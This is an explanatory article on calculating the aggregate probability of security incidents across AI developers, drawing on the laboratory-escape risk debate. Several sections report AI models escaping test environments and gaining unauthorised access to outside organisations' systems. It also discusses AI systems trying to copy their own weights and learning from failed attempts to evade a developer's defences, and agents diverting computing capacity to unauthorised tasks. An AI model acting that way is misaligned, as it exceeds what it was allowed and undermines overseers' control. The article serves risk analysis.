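# The aggregate probability of security incidents across many AI developers

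## What counts as an incident, a developer and a year at risk

The aggregate probability of security incidents is the chance that at least one organisation in a group suffers a security failure within a stated period. It can be large even when each member's own chance is small. If ten AI developers each had an independent 5% chance of an incident every year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one incident among them would be about 40% in a single year and about 92% over five years.

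The method comes largely from the study of pathogen laboratories, nuclear plants and insured computer networks. For AI, the arithmetic is easier than defining the terms. A figure like 40% means little until we have decided what counts as an incident, which organisations are among the ten developers, and what counts as a year at risk for each one.

### Basic terms

A developer here is an organisation that trains or holds advanced AI models, and it counts once however many sites it runs. A facility is a place or system where a failure can occur, such as a data centre, a cloud account or a test environment. One developer may use many facilities, and several developers may share one, so counting facilities does not give the number of developers.

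An incident is a security failure of a specified kind, such as the theft of a model or an AI system accessing outside computers without permission. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for incidents. It is usually measured in developer-years, where one developer-year is one developer at risk for one year, though test runs or attack attempts are sometimes better units. Ten developers over five years contribute fifty developer-years, and a company that starts work in July contributes half of one by the end of December. The incident rate is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure. A developer's marginal probability is its own chance of an incident, regardless of what happens to the others. The aggregate probability is the chance of at least one incident among all the developers counted.

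None of these definitions mentions harm, though one common usage requires it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the OECD's definition, under which an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights (including intellectual property), property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". If an AI system reached an outside computer but damaged nothing, that would probably be a hazard. The theft of a model that the thief never runs is harder to classify, because it infringes somebody's property rights but is not obviously a use or malfunction of the AI system.

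Defining an incident by the security failure, rather than by the harm that results, works better for estimating how often security fails. Harm may follow years after the failure or never come to light, so a count based on harm would keep changing. But a count of failures gives trivial and grave ones the same weight, unless it covers only one kind of failure at a time.

### Independence and the Poisson model

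Independence means that news of an incident at one developer does not change the probability of an incident at any other. Suppose developers A and B each have a marginal probability of 5%. If they are independent, the chance that both have an incident is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. Adding the two marginal probabilities counts that overlap twice, so the chance of at least one incident is 10% minus 0.25%, or 9.75%.

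Now suppose that A and B keep their models with the same cloud provider, and that an incident at A raises B's chance of having one to 50%. The chance that both have incidents rises to 2.5%, and the chance that at least one does falls to 7.5%. If incidents always hit both or neither, the chance of at least one falls to 5%. The marginal probabilities are the same in all three cases. This kind of dependence makes a year with no incident more likely and a year with two incidents much more likely, so the aggregate probability can't be calculated from the marginal probabilities alone.

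The standard model for counting rare events over time is the Poisson model, in which incidents arrive one at a time, at a constant average rate, and without regard to when the last one came. Its only input is the expected number of incidents, which is the rate multiplied by the exposure. One can picture the year as thousands of short slices, each with the same tiny chance of an incident. The chance that every slice passes quietly comes out at exp(−expected number), where exp is the exponential function, and so

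P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−expected number).

With ten developers and a rate of 0.05 incidents per developer-year, the expected number of incidents in a year is 0.5, and the formula gives a 39.3% probability of at least one. The earlier example gave 40.1% because it used a probability of 5% for each developer. A rate of 0.05 gives each developer a slightly lower probability, 4.9%, because the model allows one developer to have two incidents in a year. The difference is negligible at low rates but matters at higher ones. For example, a rate of two incidents a year is too high to read as a probability, and the formula converts it to 86%.

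The Poisson model assumes that incidents occur at a constant rate and independently of past incidents. These are strong assumptions, since attackers improve and one intrusion can lead to another. The model serves as a baseline for measuring departures from these assumptions.

### Kinds of incident that need separate counts

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and a second that arguably qualifies. The count is based on news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. With so few cases, including the doubtful one doubles the estimated rate.

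There is even less public information about outright theft of weights by hostile actors. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report by Alper, describes few known cases and covers letters in which the congressman Ro Khanna asked five American developers for data on every known attempt. The small number of public cases is weak evidence that weights are well protected. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report of December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below the third of five levels on RAND's security scale. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify its report.

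Distillation is a borderline case. A company that distils a rival's model trains its own on the rival's outputs without taking the weights, so this is not theft of weights under the definition above. Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of opening more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. RAND's study covers "mimicry" of weights as well as copying, and an analyst who used that wider scope might well include distillation. The analyst would then have to decide whether to count the Anthropic case as a single incident, one per firm or one per account.

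Insiders can take valuable things other than weights. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material about the company's AI chips and computing systems to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on fourteen counts. In August a judge threw out the seven espionage convictions but upheld the seven for theft of trade secrets, and in September sentenced him to a day less than twelve months, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports. All of the copying counts here as one incident at one developer, regardless of how many charges he faced or how many convictions stood.

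The insider category overlaps with the theft of weights, since an employee who copied weights would fit both. A workable rule is to sort incidents by what the thief took rather than by who the thief was. Such a case then counts as theft of weights, and the insider category covers only thefts of other secrets.

Breaches of customer data raise different counting problems. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, disclosed two breaches in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company discovered one on 6 October and that the other came later in the month through an outside cloud provider. Notion, a software company that used Fireworks, then told some of its own customers that the breaches had affected them. This is one developer and two incidents, but at least two companies if we count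 by notice to customers. Whether Fireworks counts at all depends on the word "holds" in the definition of a developer; a list restricted to companies that train the leading models would exclude it. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, adds that the intruders in the earlier breach also reached datasets and partly built models, so a single event may belong in more than one category.

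The remaining kind of incident is an AI system acting outside its permitted environment. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, in which OpenAI's systems left a test environment and broke into another AI company. Such an incident does not require an outside thief, and the opportunity for one grows with the amount of testing.

These kinds of incident differ in frequency and consequences, and a pooled rate hides both differences. Suppose each developer suffers 0.3 customer-data breaches and 0.01 thefts of weights a year. Among ten developers, the chance of at least one incident of either kind in a year is about 95%, while the chance of at least one theft of weights is about 10%. The 95% figure is accurate but wouldn't help a reader concerned about stolen models.

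### Four quantities that share a name

"The risk" of incidents across the industry can mean the chance of at least one incident, the expected number of incidents, the chance that several developers are hit, or the chance of serious harm. The table gives each of these for the ten developers with a 5% marginal probability. In one column, incidents at different developers are independent. In the other, they come from a common cause, a single fault or event that produces incidents at several developers, and it affects all ten or none. For the last row, each incident has a 10% chance of leading to serious harm, independently of the others. All the inputs are illustrative.

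| Quantity, over one year | Ten independent developers | One fault strikes all ten or none |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one incident | 40.1% | 5.0% |
| Expected number of incidents | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that two or more developers are hit | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Chance that three or more developers are hit | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| Chance of serious harm from at least one incident | 4.9% | 3.3% |

The expected number of incidents is the same in both columns, because averages add up whether or not the events are connected, but the other figures differ. An insurer who had to pay for three simultaneous claims would find the common fault about four times as dangerous as independent failures, while somebody who cared only about whether any incident happened would find it eight times safer.

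Whether to focus on the expected number of incidents or the chance of at least one depends on how harm grows with the number of incidents. If each incident does a similar amount of damage and the damages add up, as they roughly do for breaches of customer data, the expected total harm is the expected number of incidents times the average loss, and the chance of at least one adds little information. If the first incident does nearly all the damage, the expected harm is about that damage times the chance of at least one.

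Copied weights come close to the second pattern, because a developer can close a hole and change its passwords but can't recall a copy. RAND observes that once a model is publicly available, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. The developer also loses its safeguards, since anyone who holds a model's weights can bypass the limits its maker built in, according to the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

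The fit is imperfect because a thief who keeps the weights secret has not published them, and a second thief with other aims adds a further danger. The first theft also matters less where models of similar ability are already free to download. RAND lists the availability of comparable capabilities among the factors to consider when deciding how well to protect a model. However, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, argues in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that if a model can help someone do something terrible, it can still do so after its maker has released a better one.

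### The unit is part of the model

The opening example assigned the 5% risk to a developer, but Nevo calculates risk per employee. He imagines fifty employees with full access to the weights and a chief executive who is 98% confident that each one won't steal them. The chance that none of them does is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of a leak. Nevo thinks even 98% is more confidence than anyone could have in fifty people.

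His figure has no time period attached, so it is not a yearly rate. It also treats the fifty employees as independent, although they share an employer, a vetting process and perhaps a recruiter from a foreign intelligence service. Even so, it is startlingly high compared with the opening example. For fifty such people to produce a 5% yearly chance of an incident, each could contribute only about 0.1% a year. Assuming 2% per trusted employee and assuming 5% per developer both sound cautious, but the two are far apart unless the 2% is spread over about twenty years.

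The choice of unit also affects which security measures the calculation can reflect directly. RAND recommends that developers give fewer people access to model weights and move all copies onto a few closely monitored systems. These measures reduce the number of chances for failure if the calculation counts employees or facilities, but if it counts developers, the number stays at ten and the analyst has to use judgement to lower the 5% probability.

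For AI systems that leave their permitted environment, the test run is often the natural unit of exposure. If each run has a one in 100,000 chance of an incident, a developer that makes 10,000 runs a year has about a 10% yearly chance of at least one, and a developer that makes 200,000 has about an 86% chance, even if both take the same care over each run. A single rate per developer-year would average the two and be inaccurate for both. Runs are a poor unit for theft by insiders, however, because an employee's opportunity to copy files does not grow with the number of tests.

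Counting incidents by year also requires a rule for which year each incident belongs to. Ding's copying began in 2022 and went on for about a year, prosecutors indicted him in March 2024, and the jury reached its verdict in 2026. Dating an incident by the first unauthorised act matches it to the exposure that made it possible, but recent years will look safer than they were until incidents discovered late are added. Dating by disclosure avoids that revision, but it assigns old failures to later years, when the developer may have had different staff and defences.

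## The formula that treats every facility as independent

Once an analyst has defined an incident and a year at risk, the simplest way to estimate an aggregate probability is to assume that every facility has the same chance of an incident each year, independent of other facilities and other years. Researchers concerned about escapes from pathogen laboratories have used the resulting formula since at least 2014, and they have disagreed ever since about which values to put into it.

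### The derivation

Let p be the probability that one facility has an incident in one year. The facility then gets through the year without one with probability 1 − p. If N facilities are independent, the chance that all of them get through the year is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. If the years are independent too, the chance that all N facilities get through Y years is (1 − p)^(N×Y). Having at least one incident is the opposite of having none, so

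P = 1 − (1 − p)^(N×Y).

If p is 0.2%, the chance that ten facilities go ten years without an incident is 0.998^100, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one.

The Poisson model gives nearly the same answer, with p×N×Y as the expected number of incidents. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so (1 − p)^(N×Y) is close to exp(−p×N×Y) and

P ≈ 1 − exp(−p×N×Y).

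For the example above, the exact formula and the approximation both give 18.1%. With a p of 2.4%, they give 91.2% and 90.9% respectively. The expected number is close to the probability only when the expected number is well below 1. It is 0.2 in the first case and 2.4 in the second.

The approximation also makes clear that N and Y matter only through their product. Ten facilities over ten years, a hundred facilities in one year and a single facility over a century all give the same answer. That equivalence depends on four assumptions:

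- All facilities have the same p. A laboratory with ten careful workers counts the same as one with a hundred careless ones.
- p stays constant over time. Better equipment would break this assumption, and so would better attackers.
- Facilities are independent of one another. Developers that keep their models with the same cloud provider may not be.
- Years are independent of one another. A facility that had an accident last year is neither more nor less likely to have one this year, so it never closes for repairs and never learns anything.

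### Eighteen per cent or ninety-one

In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) applied the formula to laboratories that planned to make deadly bird-flu viruses spread through the air between mammals. They wanted to know how likely a worker was to catch such a virus and carry it out of the building unnoticed.

Klotz and Sylvester estimated p from a report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It listed four infections between 2004 and 2010 that had gone undetected or unreported at laboratories of biosafety level 3, the second strictest of four levels. An average of 292 laboratories were registered to work with dangerous pathogens during those seven years, which makes 2,044 laboratory-years. Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Assuming that at least ten laboratories would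 do the bird-flu research for ten years, they arrived at 18%. They considered 0.2% consistent with known escapes of the SARS virus in Asia and with known escapes from level 4 laboratories in the Soviet Union and Britain.

They also warned that their denominator was wrong. All four infections happened at level 3, but the 2,044 laboratory-years also include levels 2 and 4, so 0.2% is too low. They had asked the CDC for the number of level 3 laboratories but had not received it. If half of the registered laboratories were at level 3 (an invented share), p would be 0.39% and the chance of an escape would be 32% instead of 18%.

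Their higher figure came from a different kind of source. The US Department of Homeland Security was planning a laboratory for animal diseases in Manhattan, Kansas, and its first risk assessment put the chance of an escape at over 70% during the building's 50-year life. The escape in question was of foot-and-mouth disease virus, which infects livestock. Running the formula backwards turns this into a yearly rate:

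p = 1 − (1 − 0.70)^(1/50) = 2.4%.

At that rate, ten laboratories over ten years have a 91% chance of at least one escape. Klotz and Sylvester present this as a worst case, and it is a rather loose one. The rate used for the ten influenza laboratories was for a livestock virus at a building that did not yet exist. The conversion also relies on p staying constant for fifty years.

The Department later lowered its estimate to 0.11% over the 50 years, which implies a yearly rate about a thousand times smaller for the same building. A committee of the US National Research Council was highly critical of the new estimate. As Klotz and Sylvester quote it, the committee objected to optimistic estimates of human error, underestimates of the infectious material available for release, and "inappropriate treatment of dependencies, uncertainties, and sensitivities".

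Dependencies matter inside a facility as well as between facilities. Suppose a release requires two safeguards to fail, and each fails on 1% of occasions. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail on 0.01% of occasions. If one exhausted technician tends to neglect both, they could fail together on close to 1% of occasions. Wrongly assuming independence between a facility's safeguards therefore makes p too low, while wrongly assuming independence between facilities usually makes P too high. An analyst who makes both mistakes can't tell from the formula whether P is too high or too low.

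### Fouchier's one in a million

The most detailed case for a much lower rate came from Fouchier, a virologist whose own laboratory did this research. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015), he argued that estimates from the CDC record ignored the precautions at his facility at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. His staff handle the virus inside airtight cabinets through attached gloves and work in pairs when animals are involved. They are vaccinated and take antiviral drugs after any exposure.

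He calculated a rate per person and multiplied it by his ten workers at the end. The table restates each step as a yearly rate for a laboratory of ten to show how much each assumption contributes.

| Step in the calculation | Divides the rate by | Yearly rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years | – | 0.2% |
| Use 70,000 person-years as the denominator, for ten workers | 3.4 | 0.057% |
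| Count only viruses: no infections on record, taken as fewer than one | 4 | 0.014% |
| Sealed cabinets, training and paired work | 10 | 0.0014% |
| Vaccine, 65% effective | 2.9 | 0.0005% |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure, 80% effective | 5 | 0.0001% |

The result is one in a million per laboratory per year, about two thousand times lower than the starting rate. The first reduction comes entirely from counting people instead of laboratories. An average registered laboratory had about 34 people with access and Fouchier's had ten, so this gives his laboratory a lower rate. That seems fair if the number of accidents grows with the number of workers. He accepts that the mixed denominator makes the level 3 rate look lower than it is, but doesn't correct for it.

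The third row is weaker than it looks. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, pointed out that a record with no infections is compatible with any rate from zero to 3 divided by the number of laboratory-years. At that upper limit, the expected number of infections is 3, and the chance of seeing none is still exp(−3), or 5%. For 2,044 laboratory-years the upper limit is 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace. Lipsitch and Inglesby added that accidental infections with viruses had occurred in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan, and that underreporting is the rule internationally.

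They also objected to counting people with access, who differ greatly in how much time they spend in the laboratory, and preferred to count hours. Lipsitch and Inglesby found three known infections in 634,500 person-hours of level 3 work at the laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. That is about 1% for every 2,000 hours, or roughly one person's working year. The rate from the CDC record is about 0.006% per person with access per year, more than 150 times lower. Part of the gap may arise because the 1% covers all known infections, while the 0.006% covers only the four in the CDC record. Even so, changing the denominator from people to hours can affect the estimate more than any safety measure in the table.

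Klotz's April 2015 reply, *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, applied the formula to 30 laboratories over ten years at three different rates. The CDC rate of 0.2% gave a 45% chance of at least one escape. A rate ten times lower, Klotz's guess for a laboratory with rigorous precautions, gave 5.8%. Fouchier's rate of one in a million gave 0.03%. Klotz insisted on looking at all the laboratories together because a single laboratory at the CDC rate would have only a 2% chance of an escape over the same ten years.

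He also asked what Fouchier meant by an infection less often than once in a million years. Fouchier (2015) answered in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* that he hoped to finish the research a bit sooner than that. If the yearly chance of an incident is p, the average wait for one is 1/p years. An average wait of a million years doesn't guarantee a million safe years, because the incident is as likely to come in the first year as in any other. With a yearly chance of one in a million, the chance of at least one incident within a million years is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or 63%.

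His more serious objection was to N, which Klotz had set by taking the 15 laboratories then affected by a pause in US government funding and doubling the number to allow for the rest of the world. According to Fouchier, just over a handful of laboratories had worked on airborne transmission of bird flu, all with rigorous precautions. If that means six, the 45% becomes 11% and the 0.03% becomes 0.006%. The disagreement over N therefore changes the result by a factor of five at most, compared with about 1,500 for the disagreement over p.

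In the same reply, Fouchier conceded that the tenfold reduction for his safety measures was an assumption that needed further analysis, and that vaccines weren't readily available for some types of bird flu. He also agreed that biosafety measures can't prevent someone from deliberately removing a virus, a risk that accident rates don't include.

### Human error and a second set of records

The tenfold reduction remained in dispute. *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Klotz, 2019) counted the causes of incidents that could have exposed laboratory workers to pathogens. Human error accounted for 79% of 749 reports to the US programme that regulates the most dangerous pathogens, and for 67% of 128 reports to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Klotz argued that people drop things and prick themselves at much the same rate whatever the pathogen or biosafety level, so error rates in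 ordinary laboratories are a fair guide to those in exceptional ones.

On those percentages, equipment that never failed would prevent only a fifth to a third of incidents. A tenfold reduction would require preventing about 85% of the human errors as well. This is a good but inconclusive argument against relying on machinery alone. The percentages describe possible exposures, and among eleven actual infections Klotz could confirm human error in only three, because nobody knew how the other eight had happened. Equipment can also keep an error from causing harm. A worker who drops a dish inside an airtight cabinet is much less likely to be infected than one who drops it at an open-fronted cabinet.

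A longer manuscript from the same year, Klotz's *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*, shows how much p can vary even without any disagreement about safety measures. Klotz searched the scientific literature from 2012 to 2018 and found 14 institutions that had done this research. He then used two sets of American records to estimate the chance of at least one escape from these institutions over five years.

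The records of the regulated-pathogen programme from 2003 to 2017 contained ten infections that had clearly gone undetected or unreported and four more that might have. Over 4,067 institution-years, that gives a p of 0.25% to 0.34% and an aggregate probability of 16% to 21%. The NIH records contained 13 such infections between 2004 and 2017, but institutions had reported only sporadically, so the number of institution-years was unclear and Klotz calculated p under two assumptions. Counting each of the 58 reporting institutions from the year of its first report gave 458 institution-years and a p of 2.8%. Counting all of them from 2004 gave 812 institution-years and a p of 1.6%. The resulting aggregate probability was 68% to 87%.

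Klotz calls the gap a mystery but offers some possible reasons for it. Workers may take less care with less dangerous pathogens, and laboratories may be more diligent where the FBI helps enforce the rules. Four of the 13 NIH infections were latent tuberculosis, which spreads easily through the air but had not made anyone ill.

Part of the answer may be that an institution appears in the NIH records only if it has reported an incident, so those with nothing to report are missing from both denominators. Klotz notes that many of the 13 infections were an institution's first report, which suggests that some institutions began reporting only after something serious had happened. Both effects raise the estimate of p. Klotz regards 1.6% as the most conservative reading of the NIH data, but it could still be too high for laboratories in general. Unreported infections would bias the estimate downwards.

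The published results use different numbers of laboratories and years, so they are hard to compare directly. The last column of the next table applies each rate to the same 100 laboratory-years.

| Basis for the yearly rate | p | Published result | Over 100 laboratory-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouchier, with all his precautions | 0.0001% | 0.03% (30 laboratories, 10 years) | 0.01% |
| Klotz's guess for rigorous laboratories | 0.02% | 5.8% (30 laboratories, 10 years) | 2% |
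| CDC report, 2004–2010 | 0.2% | 18% (10 laboratories, 10 years) | 18% |
| Regulated-pathogen programme, 2003–2017 | 0.25–0.34% | 16–21% (14 institutions, 5 years) | 22–29% |
| NIH records, 2004–2017 | 1.6–2.8% | 68–87% (14 institutions, 5 years) | 80–94% |
| First official estimate for the Kansas laboratory | 2.4% | 91% (10 laboratories, 10 years) | 91% |

All of these figures come from the same formula, and changing p alone moves the result from one in ten thousand to near certainty. Nobody in this dispute objected to the algebra. Estimating p is even harder for AI developers because they have far fewer recorded incidents.

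### From incident to harm

Most laboratory escapes would not start a pandemic, and most security incidents at an AI developer would not lead to a catastrophe. The usual way to move from incidents to harm is called thinning. Suppose each incident causes serious harm with probability s, independently of the others. A facility then has a harmful incident in a given year with probability p×s, and the formula becomes

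P(serious harm) = 1 − (1 − p×s)^(N×Y).

The name comes from the Poisson model. If incidents arrive at random and we keep each one with probability s, the incidents we keep also follow a Poisson model, with s times the original rate.

In Klotz and Sylvester's worst case, an infected worker has a 30% chance of starting a pandemic. They multiplied this by the 91% chance of at least one escape and obtained 27%. This counts only one escape, but with a p of 2.4% and 100 laboratory-years, the expected number is 2.4, and each escape has its own 30% chance of starting a pandemic. With their own inputs, thinning gives a p×s of 0.72% and a pandemic probability of 1 − 0.9928^100, or about 51%, nearly twice what they reported.

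The shortcut would be correct if the research stopped for good after the first escape. That assumption is odd here because these escapes are infections that nobody notices at the time. The two methods nearly agree when incidents are rare. With a p of 0.2%, the shortcut gives 5.4% and thinning gives 5.8%.

Klotz uses the same shortcut in the later manuscript, with an s of 15%. For the lower rate from the regulated-pathogen programme, he multiplies 15.8% by 15%, which is 2.4% (he prints 2.5%), while thinning gives 2.6%. If he had used the highest NIH rate, the shortcut would have given 13% and thinning 26%.

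The 27% figure is right if the 30% describes our ignorance about the virus rather than the luck of each escape. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the virus spreads so well among people that every escape causes a pandemic, and a 70% chance that no escape does. Every escape then has the same outcome, so a second or third adds nothing to the risk from the first. The chance of a pandemic is 30% of the 91% chance of at least one escape, or 27%.

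The truth may well lie in between. If s were the same for every escape and equally likely to be 1% or 59%, its average would still be 30%. The formula gives a 2% chance of a pandemic in the first case and 76% in the second, which average to 39%. All three versions have the same expected number of harmful escapes, 0.72. Uncertainty about a common s lowers the chance of at least one such escape, but if one does occur, it raises the chance of several.

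The 2014 paper gets a range for s of 1% to 30% by varying how contagious the virus is, how the infected worker commutes, and whether the worker's acquaintances are quarantined. The 30% comes from the most pessimistic settings, and even then the outcome of each escape depends partly on luck, which favours the reading that gives 51% for the worst case. But an overall probability requires averaging over the settings, and contagiousness would be much the same for every escape of the same virus.

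Similar reasoning applies to stolen model weights. If the harm depends mainly on whether each thief is competent and malicious, the thefts are roughly independent. If it depends on whether current models can cause a catastrophe, thefts of comparable models share the same s, and the chance of at least one catastrophe grows more slowly with the number of thefts.

The two sides in the influenza dispute disagreed even more about s than about p. In his 2015 letter, Klotz put s, the chance that an escape leads to a pandemic, at 10% and the number of deaths at 140 million. Even with Fouchier's rate for p, this gives 4,200 expected deaths over ten years, or 14 per laboratory per year. Fouchier started from published estimates for s of 5% to 60% and divided them by 20,000. He assumed that vaccination and drugs would cut the amount of virus shed by an infected worker by a factor of 100, that quarantine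 would cut the worker's contacts by a factor of 100, and that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread half as well among people. With his highest resulting value, 0.003%, Klotz's calculation gives about one expected death instead of 4,200. Fouchier also rejected Klotz's figure of 140 million deaths.

Several of his reductions work only if somebody notices the exposure. Drugs reduce the chance of infection to a fifth and quarantine reduces the spread to a hundredth, so together they leave 0.2% of the original danger. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, and the worker therefore receives neither, about 10% of the danger remains, which is fifty times as much. Fouchier considers unnoticed exposures unlikely because his staff monitor the equipment electronically and by eye. But the infections that Klotz and Sylvester counted were undetected or unreported, so neither drugs nor quarantine would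 help against them.

### The formula in AI safety

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the same formula for a single AI developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. A large deployment may involve millions of running copies of a model, and the paper divides it into subsystems, such as one copy together with the software that monitors it. If each of n subsystems has an independent probability p of doing something unacceptable, such as copying its own weights off the company's servers, the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The paper calls this a naive model and doesn't recommend it.

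One reason is that developers react to failed attempts. If a developer catches an AI system trying to copy its weights, it will probably watch similar systems more closely and might shut them all down. Clymer and colleagues consider a strict policy under which a developer withdraws all its AI systems after the first clear attempt it catches. The risk then depends on the chance that any competent attempt occurs and the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one.

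Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability a, the developer catches it with probability c, and otherwise it fails unnoticed and another attempt follows. If attempts are independent, the chance that success comes first is

a + (1 − a − c)a + (1 − a − c)²a + … = a / (a + c).

With invented values of 1% for a and 9% for c, this is 10%, however many attempts the systems would otherwise make. The naive formula gives almost 100% for a thousand attempts with a 1% chance each.

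Even this version is too simple, because the attempts may not be independent. Clymer and colleagues point out that an AI system that fails without being noticed may learn about the developer's defences and do better next time. To allow for this, they suggest giving the systems some practice attempts before measuring how often they succeed. Many systems might also act at the same moment, which would remove most of the benefit of responding because the developer would have no time to do so.

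If ten developers each follow the strict policy and face the 10% risk above, and none of them learns from the others, the chance that an attempt succeeds somewhere is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If all ten withdrew their systems as soon as any one of them caught an attempt, the chance would be 10%. The formula treats facilities as independent, so it also assumes that they ignore each other's warnings.

Thinning has also reached economics. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it from the owners' work to an unauthorised task. Incidents arrive at a Poisson rate of λX, where X is the total capacity diverted and λ is the rate per unit. Each incident has an independent probability s of disrupting a software service on which many firms rely. The chance of at least one such common loss is therefore

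q = 1 − exp(−s×λ×X).

Here s is the chance that an incident spreads beyond the firm where it began. Incidents remain independent of one another, even though a single one can cost every firm money. Exposure in this model is the amount of diverted computing capacity, rather than the more usual number of firms or years.

The larger difference from the laboratory formula is that exposure responds to risk. A common loss reduces a firm's profits but not the reward an agent gets from its unauthorised task, so agents that expect a loss have more reason to divert capacity, which makes the loss more likely. In one numerical example, with s×λ set to 5 and total capacity set to 1, the same economy can end up with about 0.03, 0.35 or 0.87 of its capacity diverted. The formula then gives a roughly 14%, 83% or 99% chance of a common loss. Pinter chose the numbers to show that several outcomes are possible,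 not to estimate the actual risk. When asked for plausible values, leading AI models gave central estimates that implied a single outcome with relatively little diversion.

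## Estimating one developer's incident rate from few and incomplete records

The basic estimate of an AI developer's incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure, the same calculation Klotz and Sylvester used for laboratories. AI developers have had few public incidents, most of them in 2026, so the calculation is simple. It is harder to know how far to trust the result.

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

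The most detailed public count comes from Anthropic. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs where a Claude model could have reached the internet, or about 1 in 47,000 runs. In each incident, a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems.

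Chance alone could easily have made the count one or six instead of three. A 95% Poisson interval gives the range of rates reasonably compatible with the count. Its upper end corresponds to 8.77 expected incidents, at which a count of three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its lower end corresponds to 0.62 expected incidents, at which a count of three or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 141,006 gives an interval from about 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 230,000.

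A longer record makes the estimate much more precise. With three incidents and an estimated rate of 1 in 47,000 runs, the upper end of the interval is 14 times the lower end. Thirty incidents in ten times as many runs would give the same rate, but the upper end would be only about twice the lower end.

We convert the rate into a probability by multiplying it by a number of runs and using the Poisson formula. In 100,000 runs, the expected number of incidents is 2.13, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−2.13), or 88%. Across the rate's interval, that chance ranges from 36% to 99.8%. For 10,000 runs, the chance is 19%, with a range of 4% to 46%. So even with the best public record, we can't tell whether a developer has a one-in-three chance of an incident per 100,000 runs or is almost certain to have one.

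The interval allows only for luck in the count. It takes for granted that the incidents were independent and that Anthropic's search missed none.

### Four runs of the same scenario

The three incidents involved six runs. The designers of one test had invented a company whose name happened to match a real web domain, and in four runs of that test the model attacked the real company. The other two incidents each involved a single run.

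If we count runs instead of incidents, the rate is 6 in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, with a Poisson interval from 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 64,000. The estimate looks more precise because the ends of this interval differ by only a factor of six, but it rests on the same three incidents.

The precision is false because the four runs are not independent. Once one run of this scenario had gone wrong, other runs with the same company name and open connection were far more likely to go wrong than a run picked at random. Repeating the scenario another thousand times might have produced dozens more bad runs. Anthropic would have learned a lot about this scenario but almost nothing about how often its other tests contain such a flaw.

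A standard correction uses the variance, which measures how far a count tends to be from its average. For six independent events, the estimated variance is 6. For events that arrive in clusters, it is the sum of the squared cluster sizes, here 4² + 1² + 1² = 18. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is then 4.2 instead of 2.4, or 71% of the count. Two independent events would have the same relative uncertainty, so these six runs give about that much information about the rate.

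Six is the right count for estimating how often a run goes wrong, as long as the interval allows for the clustering, but three is better for estimating how often some new flaw leads a model into an outside organisation.

Even a count of three may overstate the evidence. All the incidents took place in test environments built by the same contractor, Irregular, and required an internet connection that neither company knew was open. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that the scenario with the unlucky company name affected several of its customers, and that the customers' disclosures do not describe materially separate incidents. A fault shared by several developers matters when their rates are combined. For Anthropic alone, one repair may have removed the cause of the whole series, so the old rate may no longer apply.

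### The choice of exposure

Irregular's own figure for the incidents is fewer than 1 in 10,000 "advanced simulations". Anthropic's rate fits within that limit, but Irregular doesn't give the number of incidents or simulations, so nobody else can calculate an interval. Two incidents in 25,000 simulations and 80 in a million would both be a rate of 1 in 12,500, but the upper end of the interval would be about 1 in 3,500 in the first case and 1 in 10,000 in the second.

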